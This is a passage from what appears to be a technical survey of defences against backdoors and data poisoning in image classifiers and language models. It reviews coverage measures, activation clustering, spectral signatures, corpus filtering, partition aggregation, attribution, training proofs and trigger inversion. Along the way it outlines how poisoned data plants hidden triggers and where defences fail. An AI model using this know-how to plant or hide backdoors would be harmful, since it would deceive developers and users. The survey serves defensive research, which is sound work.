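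Coverage therefore rose under five settings and fell under four. Three of those four were versions of neuron coverage or condition/decision coverage, and Usman and colleagues concluded that no version of either measure could distinguish the test sets. Coverage could fall because each stamped image replaced a clean one, which may have been the only image to meet some condition.

The rise in TKNC is doubtful. A neuron among the ten most active in its layer is also among the thousand most active, so coverage cannot fall when K grows. But for LeNet-1, another digit classifier, the reported coverage drops from 88.57% with K = 10 to 1.0% with K = 1,000. The software must have used K in some other way. The published charts also scale each measure by its own largest change, so a tiny rise in one measure can look as big as a large rise in another.

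The number of images that met each condition is more informative. In the clean set, no neuron exceeded its training range for more than about one image. With 100 stamped images in the set, one neuron did so for about 65, but the average over all neurons was only 0.07 images, so the effect was limited to a small part of the network. In a similar experiment on another network with the same layers, the average was 0.68 with 100 adversarial examples. SNAC was therefore triggered more broadly by images that had nothing to do with a backdoor.

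The ranges in this experiment probably came from clean images. If they had included the 600 stamped training images, a stamped test image would have had roughly a 1 in 601 chance of setting a new maximum for a given neuron. In practice, a defender may have only the poisoned training set. Boundary coverage would then barely increase on stamped test images, because the ranges would already include activations from stamped training images.

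The experiment shows that some measures change when the tests already include triggered images, but it does not show that clean tests can expose a backdoor. Part of it is evidence against that idea, because the 1,000 clean images alone gave 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 in a network with a working backdoor. Even the least active neuron responded to about 31 of those images. Full neuron coverage therefore does not imply that a network has no backdoor.

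Demanding high coverage on the more sensitive measures would not solve the problem. Usman and colleagues measured NBC on the standard test sets of five other networks, and it ranged from 0.58% to 5.55%, since ordinary test images resemble the training images. A tester investigating unmet conditions would therefore have to examine nearly every condition. Some conditions are also impossible to meet. For example, a neuron that outputs 0 for every negative sum can never go below a recorded minimum of 0.

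### Whether coverage finds errors or only unfamiliar inputs

A trigger pushes neurons out of their usual range partly because it is unusual, and many harmless inputs are unusual too. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of altering a text from the effect of making a language model fail. They started with 5,000 test examples that a model had classified correctly. They made one set of altered texts that the model still classified correctly, for instance with a typing error in a word, and another set that it misclassified. They added each set to the original examples and compared how much coverage rose.

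In decoder-only models, the design behind most current chatbots, NBC rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless changes and 22.1 points with the errors. In encoder-decoder models, the harmless changes raised it more, by 20.8 points compared with 19.9 for the errors. Over all 33 combinations of measure, setting and model design, the errors raised coverage by an average of only 0.28 points more than the harmless changes did. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so the measures did respond to errors, but far too weakly to distinguish them from harmless changes.

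Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, partly defend coverage measures that rise for harmless changes. An altered input may lie closer to the point where the network changes its answer, so it can be a useful test even if the network gets it right. They made 101 deliberately faulty copies of an image classifier. The original test images exposed 44 of them, and altered images that had not changed the original network's answers exposed 46. The difference is small, but it shows that such images have some value as tests.

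Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, asked whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests. They added a term to two standard methods of making adversarial examples that rewards more even activation across a layer, which tends to raise coverage. They generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks, including two that steer a car, and counted an image as finding a defect if it changed the network's answer.

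Of 64 correlations between coverage and the share of successful attacks, only two were strong and positive, both from the same network and attack method, while 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images and a bias towards certain answers. The average attack success rate fell from 65% without the extra term to 35% with the term at its highest weight.

Part of this fall may come from the method itself, because a search that must also make activations more even has less freedom to fool the network. The results are therefore better evidence against using coverage as a target than against measuring it. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly warn against generating tests just to increase neuron coverage, but they do not call the measure useless.

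*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* raised a more basic objection in 2019. It reports that adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space that coverage measures define, while natural examples are sparse. If so, a correct answer on one input is little evidence that the network will answer correctly on other inputs in the same section of that space. In the pump program, by contrast, a test that runs a simple assignment at least shows what that assignment does.

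Later researchers tried to improve on counting individual neurons. Neural coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the covariance between neurons, a number that measures how far two activations vary together. For a layer of m neurons, it is

NLC = (1 / m²) × Σ |cov(i, j)|

where the sum runs over all pairs i and j, including each neuron with itself. The results for the separate layers then add up to a total.

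Kim and colleagues argue that NLC does not qualify as a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. It is 62.5 if 5 and −5 come first, and 100 if 10 and −10 come first. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest.

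NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop. In the networks that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, and a backdoor that mainly affected an earlier layer might barely change that total. They accept that NLC could still guide software that generates tests. Simple measures such as NC and KMNC avoid the problems with order and extra tests, because a condition stays met once a test has met it.

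Kim and colleagues also point out that coverage is different from the ability to find faults. A set of unusual tests may find many faults while covering little of the network's normal behaviour. A backdoor is an extreme case, because a few stamped images would be enough to reveal it, but their coverage could be lower than that of a thousand clean ones.

### Coverage in language models

Some of these measures take a lot of storage to calculate for large language models. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, ruled out KMNC, NBC and SNAC because they need every neuron's range over the whole training set. Storing the activations for 8,000 queries, about 0.0002% of the training data, took 5.2 terabytes. Ren and colleagues calculated all three measures using smaller training sets for particular tasks, so the boundaries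 describe what is normal for each task rather than for everything the model has learned.

Zhou and colleagues found clear differences in coverage between normal queries and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. A detector based on activations distinguished the two with an average accuracy of 93.61%. This result is useful for jailbreaks, but the researchers had collections of both kinds of query to compare. Someone looking for an unknown backdoor has no triggered prompts to compare with normal ones.

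Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in the text, which would also make a short trigger hard to see. If a trigger raises a neuron's activation by 20 at one token out of 128, the average rises by only about 0.16, unless the trigger also affects the neuron at other tokens.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, replaced neurons with safety concepts. They ran a small set of harmful prompts through a model and found the main directions in which its internal activations varied. For a new prompt x, the strength of concept j is

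fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the list of activations at one layer, μ is its average over the harmful prompts and vⱼ is one of the directions. RACC measures how well a set of prompts covers these concepts and their combinations. It gave credit for effective jailbreaks and largely ignored repetitive or harmless prompts, which raised the neuron-based measures.

That makes RACC better suited to testing for jailbreaks, but probably worse at finding backdoors. It ignores harmless-looking prompts by design, and a backdoor trigger can look harmless, such as an ordinary file path. Its directions also come from previously collected harmful prompts, so they may not cover unexpected behaviour.

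### Comparing datasets and networks

Coverage is more convincing as a way to compare datasets. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, it tracked how varied the inputs were in 26 of 33 configurations, and how evenly they were spread over the categories in 30. Usman and colleagues found something similar when they compared sets of 800 images that contained between one and ten different digits. In 11 of their 14 settings, coverage was highest when all ten digits were present. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 was again uninformative, since images of a single digit were enough to reach 100%.

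Ashmore and Banks suggest using coverage to decide whether to collect more training data, and to choose between networks that perform about equally well. Using it to choose between networks needs care if one of them could have a backdoor, because the poisoned digit classifier would have reached 100% basic neuron coverage.

Recent work often counts learned features instead of neurons. Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021), in *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that a single neuron has no clear meaning of its own. They extract a few features from each layer, divide each feature's range into intervals and record which intervals the tests reach. *Less is Enough* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The method lists the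 task-relevant features that one dataset activates and checks which of them another dataset does not activate.

A defender could apply the same comparison to suspect and trusted data. A feature that appeared only in the suspect set would be worth investigating, although it could just as well come from a harmless topic missing from the trusted set.

### Using neurons to guide a backdoor search

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CatchBackdoor*, use the inside of a network to search for a backdoor without having a triggered input. Their method borrows from fuzzing, in which a program makes many small changes to an input and keeps those that bring it closer to a goal. It does not try to activate every neuron. It looks for the few that have the most influence on the answer, in four steps:

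1. Run a clean image or random noise through the network, and find the neurons in each layer whose activations most affect the loss. Jin and colleagues call the chain of these neurons a path.
2. Change the input repeatedly to increase the influence of the neurons on the path. In a backdoored network, different starting images should lead to nearly the same path.
3. Calculate which changes to the pixels would most strengthen that path, and add this pattern to the original images.
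4. Check the network's answers. If more than half of them switch to one particular label, the network probably has a backdoor.

In a small digit classifier, the path settled after about 35 rounds. Its overlap with the path of real triggered images was then about 0.6, where 1 means identical sets of neurons. The overlap was similar whether the search started from a digit, noise or an image from another dataset. Jin and colleagues tested the method on seven image classifiers and 11 kinds of attack, and report that it detected the stealthier attacks about twice as well as earlier methods.

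CatchBackdoor detects backdoors that plain coverage misses because its final check tests for the target behaviour rather than for unusual activations. It still searches for only one kind of backdoor, since it assumes a single trigger and a single target label and adds a pattern directly to the pixels, an operation with no simple equivalent in text.

### What an uncovered neuron means

Usman and colleagues describe a small network in which no test activated one of the neurons. They write that the neuron may be unnecessary, in which case a developer could remove it, or that the tests may not have exercised it properly. The neuron could also be part of a backdoor, since attackers can edit neurons that are dormant on normal inputs. Some defences remove inactive neurons for this reason.

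Uncovered neurons can be common even without an attack. TinyTaxiNet, a small network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centre line of a runway, had a neuron coverage of 67.65% on 7,386 test images, meaning that about a third of its neurons never produced an output above 0. Usman and colleagues suspected that the simulated test images were not varied enough, but the uncovered neurons could also be useless.

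The poisoned digit classifier had uncovered neurons once the threshold was 0.2 or higher. At least one of them remained uncovered after the researchers added 100 images stamped with the white square, so the square did not strongly activate it. The neurons that the backdoor worked through were all active on some clean images. A tester who inspected the uncovered neurons in this network would therefore have examined at least one that had little to do with the backdoor.

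An engineer can learn more about an uncovered neuron by running the original training data through the network. If the neuron outputs 0 for every training example, it contributes nothing to the network's response to any poisoned example among them. If a small group of examples activates the neuron strongly, the engineer can look at what those examples have in common, such as a white square and the label 7. This check requires the training data, and it can miss a backdoor that an attacker added by editing the weights.

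## Finding poisoned examples in the training data

A defender who has the training set can search it for poisoned examples, remove them and retrain the network. Nobody can read a large dataset in full, and poisoned examples may look harmless anyway. Most methods therefore train a network on the suspect data and then examine how it responds to each example.

### Clustering the activations

A network with the stamped-digit backdoor answers 7 to a real seven because of its shape, and to a stamped 3 because of the white square. The answer is the same, but the activations that lead to it should differ. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, use this difference in five steps:

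1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the answer.
3. Group the examples by label, and compress each example's activations to about ten numbers.
4. Split each group in two with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres.
5. Decide whether either cluster contains poison.

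The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. The simplest check is to compare their sizes. Clean classes split fairly evenly, 70 to 30 at worst, while poisoned classes usually split into a small cluster of poison and a large one of clean examples. In the stamped-digit training set, stamped images make up about 9% of the images labelled 7, so a cluster of that size would stand out.

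Another check is the silhouette score, which measures how clearly the two clusters are separated. It was usually higher for poisoned classes, but one poisoned class of traffic signs scored 0.09, the same as its clean version. The most reliable check was to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and then use it to classify the excluded examples. The retrained network should recognise most real 7s as 7s and most stamped 3s as 3s.

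When Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each class of handwritten digits, clustering the network's features correctly sorted 99.97% of the images as poisoned or clean, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs, or on film reviews where the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse". In all these tests, though, poisoned examples made up at least 10% of the targeted class.

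### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead of splitting the class in two. Let R(xᵢ) be the list of activations for example xᵢ at a late layer. For each class, the method works as follows:

1. Calculate the average R̄ of the activations and subtract it from each R(xᵢ).
2. Find the direction v in which the centred activations vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that lists them.
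3. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks an attacker could have added.

The defender then trains a new network from scratch on what remains.

The method works because a distant group of examples increases the variance along the line that joins it to the rest. If poison makes up a share ε of the class and its average lies a distance d from the clean average, it adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in that direction. Suppose both groups have a variance of 1 in every direction, ε is 5% and d is 11. The poison adds about 5.7, so v points along that line. Poisoned examples score about 110 on average, and clean ones about 1.3.

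Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the two groups almost completely if

d² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. For 5% poison, the distance must be about 11 standard deviations. For 0.5%, it must be about 35, so rarer poison has to look more unusual to the network.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, adding 250 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. After removal and retraining, the attack success rate was usually within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. In many runs no poisoned image remained. In the worst run, 57 remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. More poisoned images tended to remain when the backdoor had been weak before removal, probably because the network had not learned to represent the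 trigger as strongly.

The defender does not know which class the attacker chose, so the method removes 375 images from each of the ten classes. At least 3,500 of these 3,750 images are clean. Removing them did little harm to CIFAR-10 networks, whose accuracy on normal images stayed between 92% and 93%.

### How the two methods did later

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) retested both methods on CIFAR-10, where they did much worse. The table gives the network's accuracy on images with the trigger. A perfect defence would give about 86%. Some attacks used poisoned images with wrong labels, while others kept the correct labels, which makes the poison harder for a person to notice.

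| Labels and share of poison | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 1.5% (first attack) | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% |
| Wrong, 5% (first attack) | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% |
| Wrong, 1.5% (second attack) | 49.6% | 48.9% | 78.2% |
| Wrong, 5% (second attack) | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% |
| Correct, 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% |
| Correct, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% |

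Activation clustering had almost no effect against attacks that use wrong labels, the kind it was designed for. Khaddaj and colleagues used a different network and wrote their own version of the spectral method, so some of the gap may come from these differences in setup. Even so, a defender cannot rely on the near-perfect results of 2018.

Other researchers found similar problems. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the features of poisoned and clean images overlap when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many sets of clean images had silhouette scores as high as those of sets that included images with a trigger. More recently, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applied the spectral method to models of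 program code. In that paper, poisoning 1% of the data was enough for an attack success rate of 100%.

### Whether a trigger differs from an ordinary feature

Khaddaj and colleagues also argue that no method can detect poison without making assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then tended to see a cat when someone added a hat to another picture. Each poisoned image was a plausible, correctly labelled photograph of a cat, so nothing in the data marks the hat as a trigger.

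Some patterns control a classifier's output even though no attacker planted them. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph makes an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and antlers push a CIFAR-10 classifier towards "deer". A search for patterns that control the output would find these too.

Every defence therefore needs an assumption, and an attacker can try to break it. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poison forms a separate group in the network's features. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the network's average output on examples with some feature, after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The output could be, for instance, how strongly the network favours the label given in the dataset. The strength of the feature is then

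s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example changes the result. For a working backdoor, g is low with no poisoned examples and high with all of them, so s must be large somewhere in between.

To measure this, they trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and estimated how much each training image affected the answer on every other image. They then searched for a group of images that strongly supported each other's labels, removed the most suspicious 10% of the data and retrained. Accuracy on triggered images rose to 83–85% in all eight attacks.

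The assumption failed in one experiment with 5% poison. Half of the data still contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was almost zero. To make the assumption hold, the researchers had to train on random 30% subsets instead and remove 20% of the data. A defender who did not know how much poison to expect might not choose the right subset size. Training 100,000 networks is also infeasible for a large language model.

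An existing method, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better in six of the eight attacks. It assumes that poisoned examples do not help the network classify clean ones. In an attack with correct labels, where this assumption is less likely to hold, accuracy on triggered images was only 71.3%.

### Filtering a pretraining corpus

Poison is far rarer in the pretraining data of a language model. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 260 billion tokens to backdoor a model. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the corpus contains 260 million documents, and about one in a million is poisoned.

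A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents would discard about 260,000 of them. If it also caught 150 of the 250 poisoned documents, 100 would remain, and the attack failed at that number. Catching fewer might be enough to defeat the attack, since the researchers tested no amount between 100 and 250.

A developer who discards everything the filter flags loses only 0.1% of the corpus, which is acceptable unless the filter tends to remove something valuable, such as text in a rare language. The false positives are a bigger problem for someone who wants to know whether an attack took place. Only about one in 1,700 flagged documents is poisoned, and reading every flagged document at a minute each would take one person more than 4,300 hours.

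The attacker can also add more poisoned documents. If a filter catches 60% of them, an attacker who places 625 still gets 250 through. If the attacker places 2,500, the filter must catch 96% to leave only 100.

The methods for image classifiers do not transfer easily to web text, which has no class labels to group it by. One poisoned document in a million is also too few for the proof behind spectral signatures, which would require the poisoned documents to lie about 2,500 standard deviations from the clean text. The method might still work at shorter distances, but the proof gives no reason to expect that.

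Fine-tuning data is easier to search because the sets are smaller and poison can make up a larger share. *SCOUT* (2025) trains a temporary classifier on part of the data and measures how strongly each token pushes it towards a given class. It then leaves out examples with suspiciously influential tokens when training the real model. The extra steps take 19% to 32% as long as one fine-tuning run. A token in a clean example can also be influential, such as "terrible" in a film review, so the objection about natural features applies here too.

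### Poison that has no effect by itself

Another way to vet a batch of data is to train a model on it and see whether the model misbehaves. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, show that this can fail because clean data sometimes strengthens the effect of poisoned data. They told Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting examples contained no German words. When they trained a fresh copy of the model on these examples, it never answered in German.

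The researchers then added 100,000 number lists for other users, which the model had written without the German instruction. The newly trained model gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none of those that did not. Training longer on the poison alone did not have this effect.

They explain it with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could be the reason for the German influence. Training tends to link the influence to the task, which is absent when someone asks an ordinary question. The clean examples have the same task without the influence, so the name becomes the better explanation.

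A small digit classifier behaved similarly. The researchers added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The training set also had clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When images of these digits had the patch, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training set raised this share to 60.5%.

Another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, did not need clean data to learn the German backdoor when it had 100,000 poisoned examples. Even so, a filter that judges each batch separately could approve both the poisoned and the clean number lists, and reading them would not reveal the backdoor. To check for one, a tester could mix the suspect data with clean data of the same kind before training, but would still have to include the trigger in the test questions.

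### Limiting the influence of any one example

A defender can also leave the poisoned examples in and limit the damage. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k parts and trains a separate model on each. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so adding one example cannot move the others. The models then vote on each input.

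Suppose that the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂. Adding or removing one training example changes one part of the data, and therefore at most one model. In the worst case, that model switches from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. After r changes, the lead is still at least

n₁ − n₂ − 2r

so the answer is guaranteed to stay the same if r is less than half of the lead. If r is exactly half, the result can be a tie, and the outcome depends on the rule for breaking ties.

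To tolerate 250 added examples, the defender therefore needs a lead of about 500 votes. The lead cannot exceed the number of models, so the defender needs at least 500 models, and more if they ever disagree. An altered example counts as one removal and one addition, so it can reduce the lead by twice as much as an added example.

This guarantee applies to a particular input, which may contain a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee protects against a backdoor only if the trigger would not have worked without poisoned training data. If a tennis ball fools models trained on clean data, the vote would still be wrong.

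The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. The last column shows how many training examples can be added or removed with half of the test images still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
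| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

The guarantee reached 250 changes only for the digits. Even there, it would not have covered the stamped-digit attack for most images, because altering 600 images counts as 1,200 changes. The vote might still have been right, but this method could not have proved it.

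A language model would lose far more. Splitting 260 billion tokens among 500 models gives each one 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, while the full dataset is enough for 13 billion. Almost all of these small models would also have to give the same answer for the guarantee to cover 250 poisoned documents.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets somewhat larger guarantees by using each part of the data in several models. Much larger gains may not be possible. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided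 that each model learns from as few examples as possible.

### Tracing a bad output to its source

If a deployed model does something harmful, its developer can use data attribution to look for the training examples responsible. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain and compare the two models, but this takes too much compute for large models. It would also miss most backdoors, because removing one of, say, 250 poisoned examples leaves 249 that train the model to behave the same way.

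Influence functions use gradients to estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. These gradients describe how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use activations instead. They describe each example with two lists of numbers from one layer of the model. One is the activations at the last token of the prompt, and the other is the change in activations that would make the first token of the response more likely. They suspect the training examples whose lists closely match those of the bad output.

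The researchers fine-tuned three language models on data with a backdoor, and the attacks then succeeded more than 99% of the time. Of the 250 examples that their method ranked highest, at least 99.7% were poisoned. For six earlier methods and a variant of one of them, the figure was between 4% and 8%, not much better than choosing at random. One of these, LESS, was nevertheless good at finding openly harmful training examples, with 90% to 98% of its top ten correct.

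These results depend on already having an output that the trigger caused, so the method is useful only after an incident. Similarity also doesn't prove that a training example caused the output. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) sets a harder test with 5,000 training examples. Of these, 500 pair a trigger in a certain context with a wrong answer, and another 500 contain the trigger but are harmless. A method that only detects the trigger would flag both kinds.

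### Provenance records and proofs of training

Provenance records list where each training example came from and who changed it. If attribution identifies one poisoned document, the developer can use the records to find everything else from the same source. They need to be detailed, because a web address alone does not distinguish an article from a stranger's comment below it.

Chen and colleagues discuss a 2017 defence that used provenance to look for data that made a model less accurate. They consider it unsuitable for backdoors, because a backdoor barely affects accuracy on clean examples and the defender has no triggered examples to test. The defence also requires extensive retraining.

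A record is only useful if the developer trained on the data it lists. *PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for an auditor to check this after each training step. The developer hands over the new weights, the batch of data and the settings, including the random seed. The auditor starts from the previous weights, repeats the step for the last layers only, and compares the result with the developer's. A difference larger than the normal variation between honest runs suggests that the developer used other data.

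In tests on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, checking only the final layer revealed undeclared poison in most of the models when the poison made up 10% of a batch. In one Llama model, the poison showed up only at 50%, though checking a few more layers helped. The check was up to three times faster than the training step.

The method requires both sides to use identical hardware, and Seddik and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning. Each batch contained 16,384 tokens, or about 128 maximum-length examples, so 10% poison meant about 13 poisoned examples. A single poisoned document in a much larger pretraining batch would change the weights far less. More importantly, the check still passes if the declared data contains the poison, so it protects against a dishonest trainer but not against an outsider who plants text on the web.

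Even a perfect check of the training data and procedure would not rule out a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a trainer can follow the prescribed procedure and still insert one by manipulating the random numbers used in training. An auditor would therefore also need to control how those numbers are chosen, rather than accept a seed from the trainer.

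## Recovering the trigger from a finished model

People who download a model usually get its weights without the training data, so they have no examples to filter. They may still be able to recover a trigger, because the weights must contain whatever makes the network respond to it. Trigger inversion is the search for an input pattern that acts as a trigger in the model. A defender who finds one has evidence of a backdoor and can use the pattern to study the model or retrain it to ignore the trigger.

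### The smallest patch that forces a label

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method for image classifiers. The defender needs the trained network and some correctly labelled clean images. To make an ordinary classifier label every digit a 4, the defender must change many pixels, because the change has to outweigh whatever the image shows. In the network trained on stamped digits, a small white square is enough to make the network label almost any image a 7. Neural Cleanse therefore measures the size of the smallest patch that forces each label.

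A patch consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives a number from 0 to 1 for how far the pattern replaces the original pixel. For each pixel of an image x, the patched value is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each label t, the method looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the clean images. Here f(x′) is the network's prediction, ℓ is a loss that is low when the prediction is t, and |m| is the sum of all the numbers in the mask. A mask that completely covers a 4 × 4 square and nothing else has a size of 16.

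The second term penalises large patches. Without it, the search could return a picture of a 7 that covers the whole image. The method adjusts λ during the search so that the patch still works on more than 99% of the images. Like training, the search uses gradients, but it changes the mask and pattern instead of the weights.

The result is one mask size per label. To decide whether any of them is unusually small, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The anomaly index of a label with mask size s is

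|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the median absolute deviation comparable to a standard deviation if the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a label if its anomaly index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose that a search on a digit classifier gives these sizes:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
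| Mask size | 60 | 62 | 65 | 58 | 70 | 66 | 61 | 14 | 63 | 68 |
| Distance from median | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 48.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The median size is 62.5 and the median distance is 3.0. The index for the digit 7 is 48.5 / (1.4826 × 3.0), or about 10.9, far above the threshold of 2. No other digit has an index above 1.7. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the index for the 7 would be only 2.9, because the outlier increases the standard deviation.

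### What Neural Cleanse found and where it failed

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored image classifiers. They poisoned four themselves, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two were face-recognition networks from an earlier attack, with triggers that covered 7%. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while the clean versions were all below 2.

In four of the six networks, the method flagged only the correct label. In another it also flagged one label that had no backdoor, and in a network that recognised 1,283 people it also flagged 23 such labels. Wang and colleagues did not consider these false alarms a serious problem, because a small patch can make the network output those labels. But ordinary features such as the tennis ball can have the same effect, so finding a small patch does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

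The recovered patches were often smaller than the real triggers. In the digit classifier, the patch was in the same corner as the white square but had a size of 12 instead of 16. In the two networks from the earlier attack, each patch was less than a sixth of the trigger's size and in a different part of the image. All the recovered patches worked on more than 97.5% of images. The search finds a pattern that the network responds to, which may not be the one the attacker chose.

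The search time grows with the number of labels. Searching the network with 1,283 labels took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by stopping the first search early and continuing mainly with the 100 most suspicious labels.

The method can miss large triggers because it searches for small ones. In a traffic-sign classifier, the infected label no longer stood out when the white square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. In the invented example, a mask size of 55 for the digit 7 would give an index of only 1.7, and the network would pass.

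The outlier test also assumes that most labels are clean. It became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 traffic signs had their own backdoors, and in the digit classifier it could handle at most three infected labels. The search itself still worked on the traffic signs, where every infected label had a smaller mask than every clean one. A person who looked at the patches might have noticed the backdoors.

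When one label had nine triggers in different places, a single run of detection found only one. Three rounds of detection and retraining disabled all nine.

The basic search also looks for a patch that works on every image. An attacker can instead make the trigger work only on images of one class. To find such a backdoor, the defender has to run a search for every pair of original and target labels, which means 1,806 searches for a model that classifies 43 traffic signs. Wang and colleagues did this successfully for one digit classifier. A trigger that changes from image to image is even harder to find, because no single mask and pattern describes it.

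*Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) points out that inversion methods assume a particular way of adding the trigger to the input. It proposes estimating the backdoor's effect on the activations instead, so that one search can cover several kinds of trigger.

### Why the search does not carry over to language models

A classifier has a short list of possible target labels, but a language model's target can be any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seven-token target sentence. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible targets of this length, and Neural Cleanse would need a separate search for each.

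The search for a trigger is difficult even if the defender knows the target output. Gradients are a much poorer guide for text than for images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter but no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". The trigger must also work on many different prompts and make the model produce every token of the target in the right order.

Because the target is unknown, Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and target together. They planted a backdoor in Llama 2 7B and ran four existing search methods on it. After 1,000 rounds, all four had a loss of around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target. On a larger set of models, five adapted methods had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

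A search for triggers will also find ordinary words that push even a clean model towards a particular answer. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a model towards "positive", and proposes excluding such words. Its method uses a greedy search, which keeps the best option at each step instead of trying every combination. The method needs a list of possible target responses and some clean prompts for each.

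### Searching for the target instead

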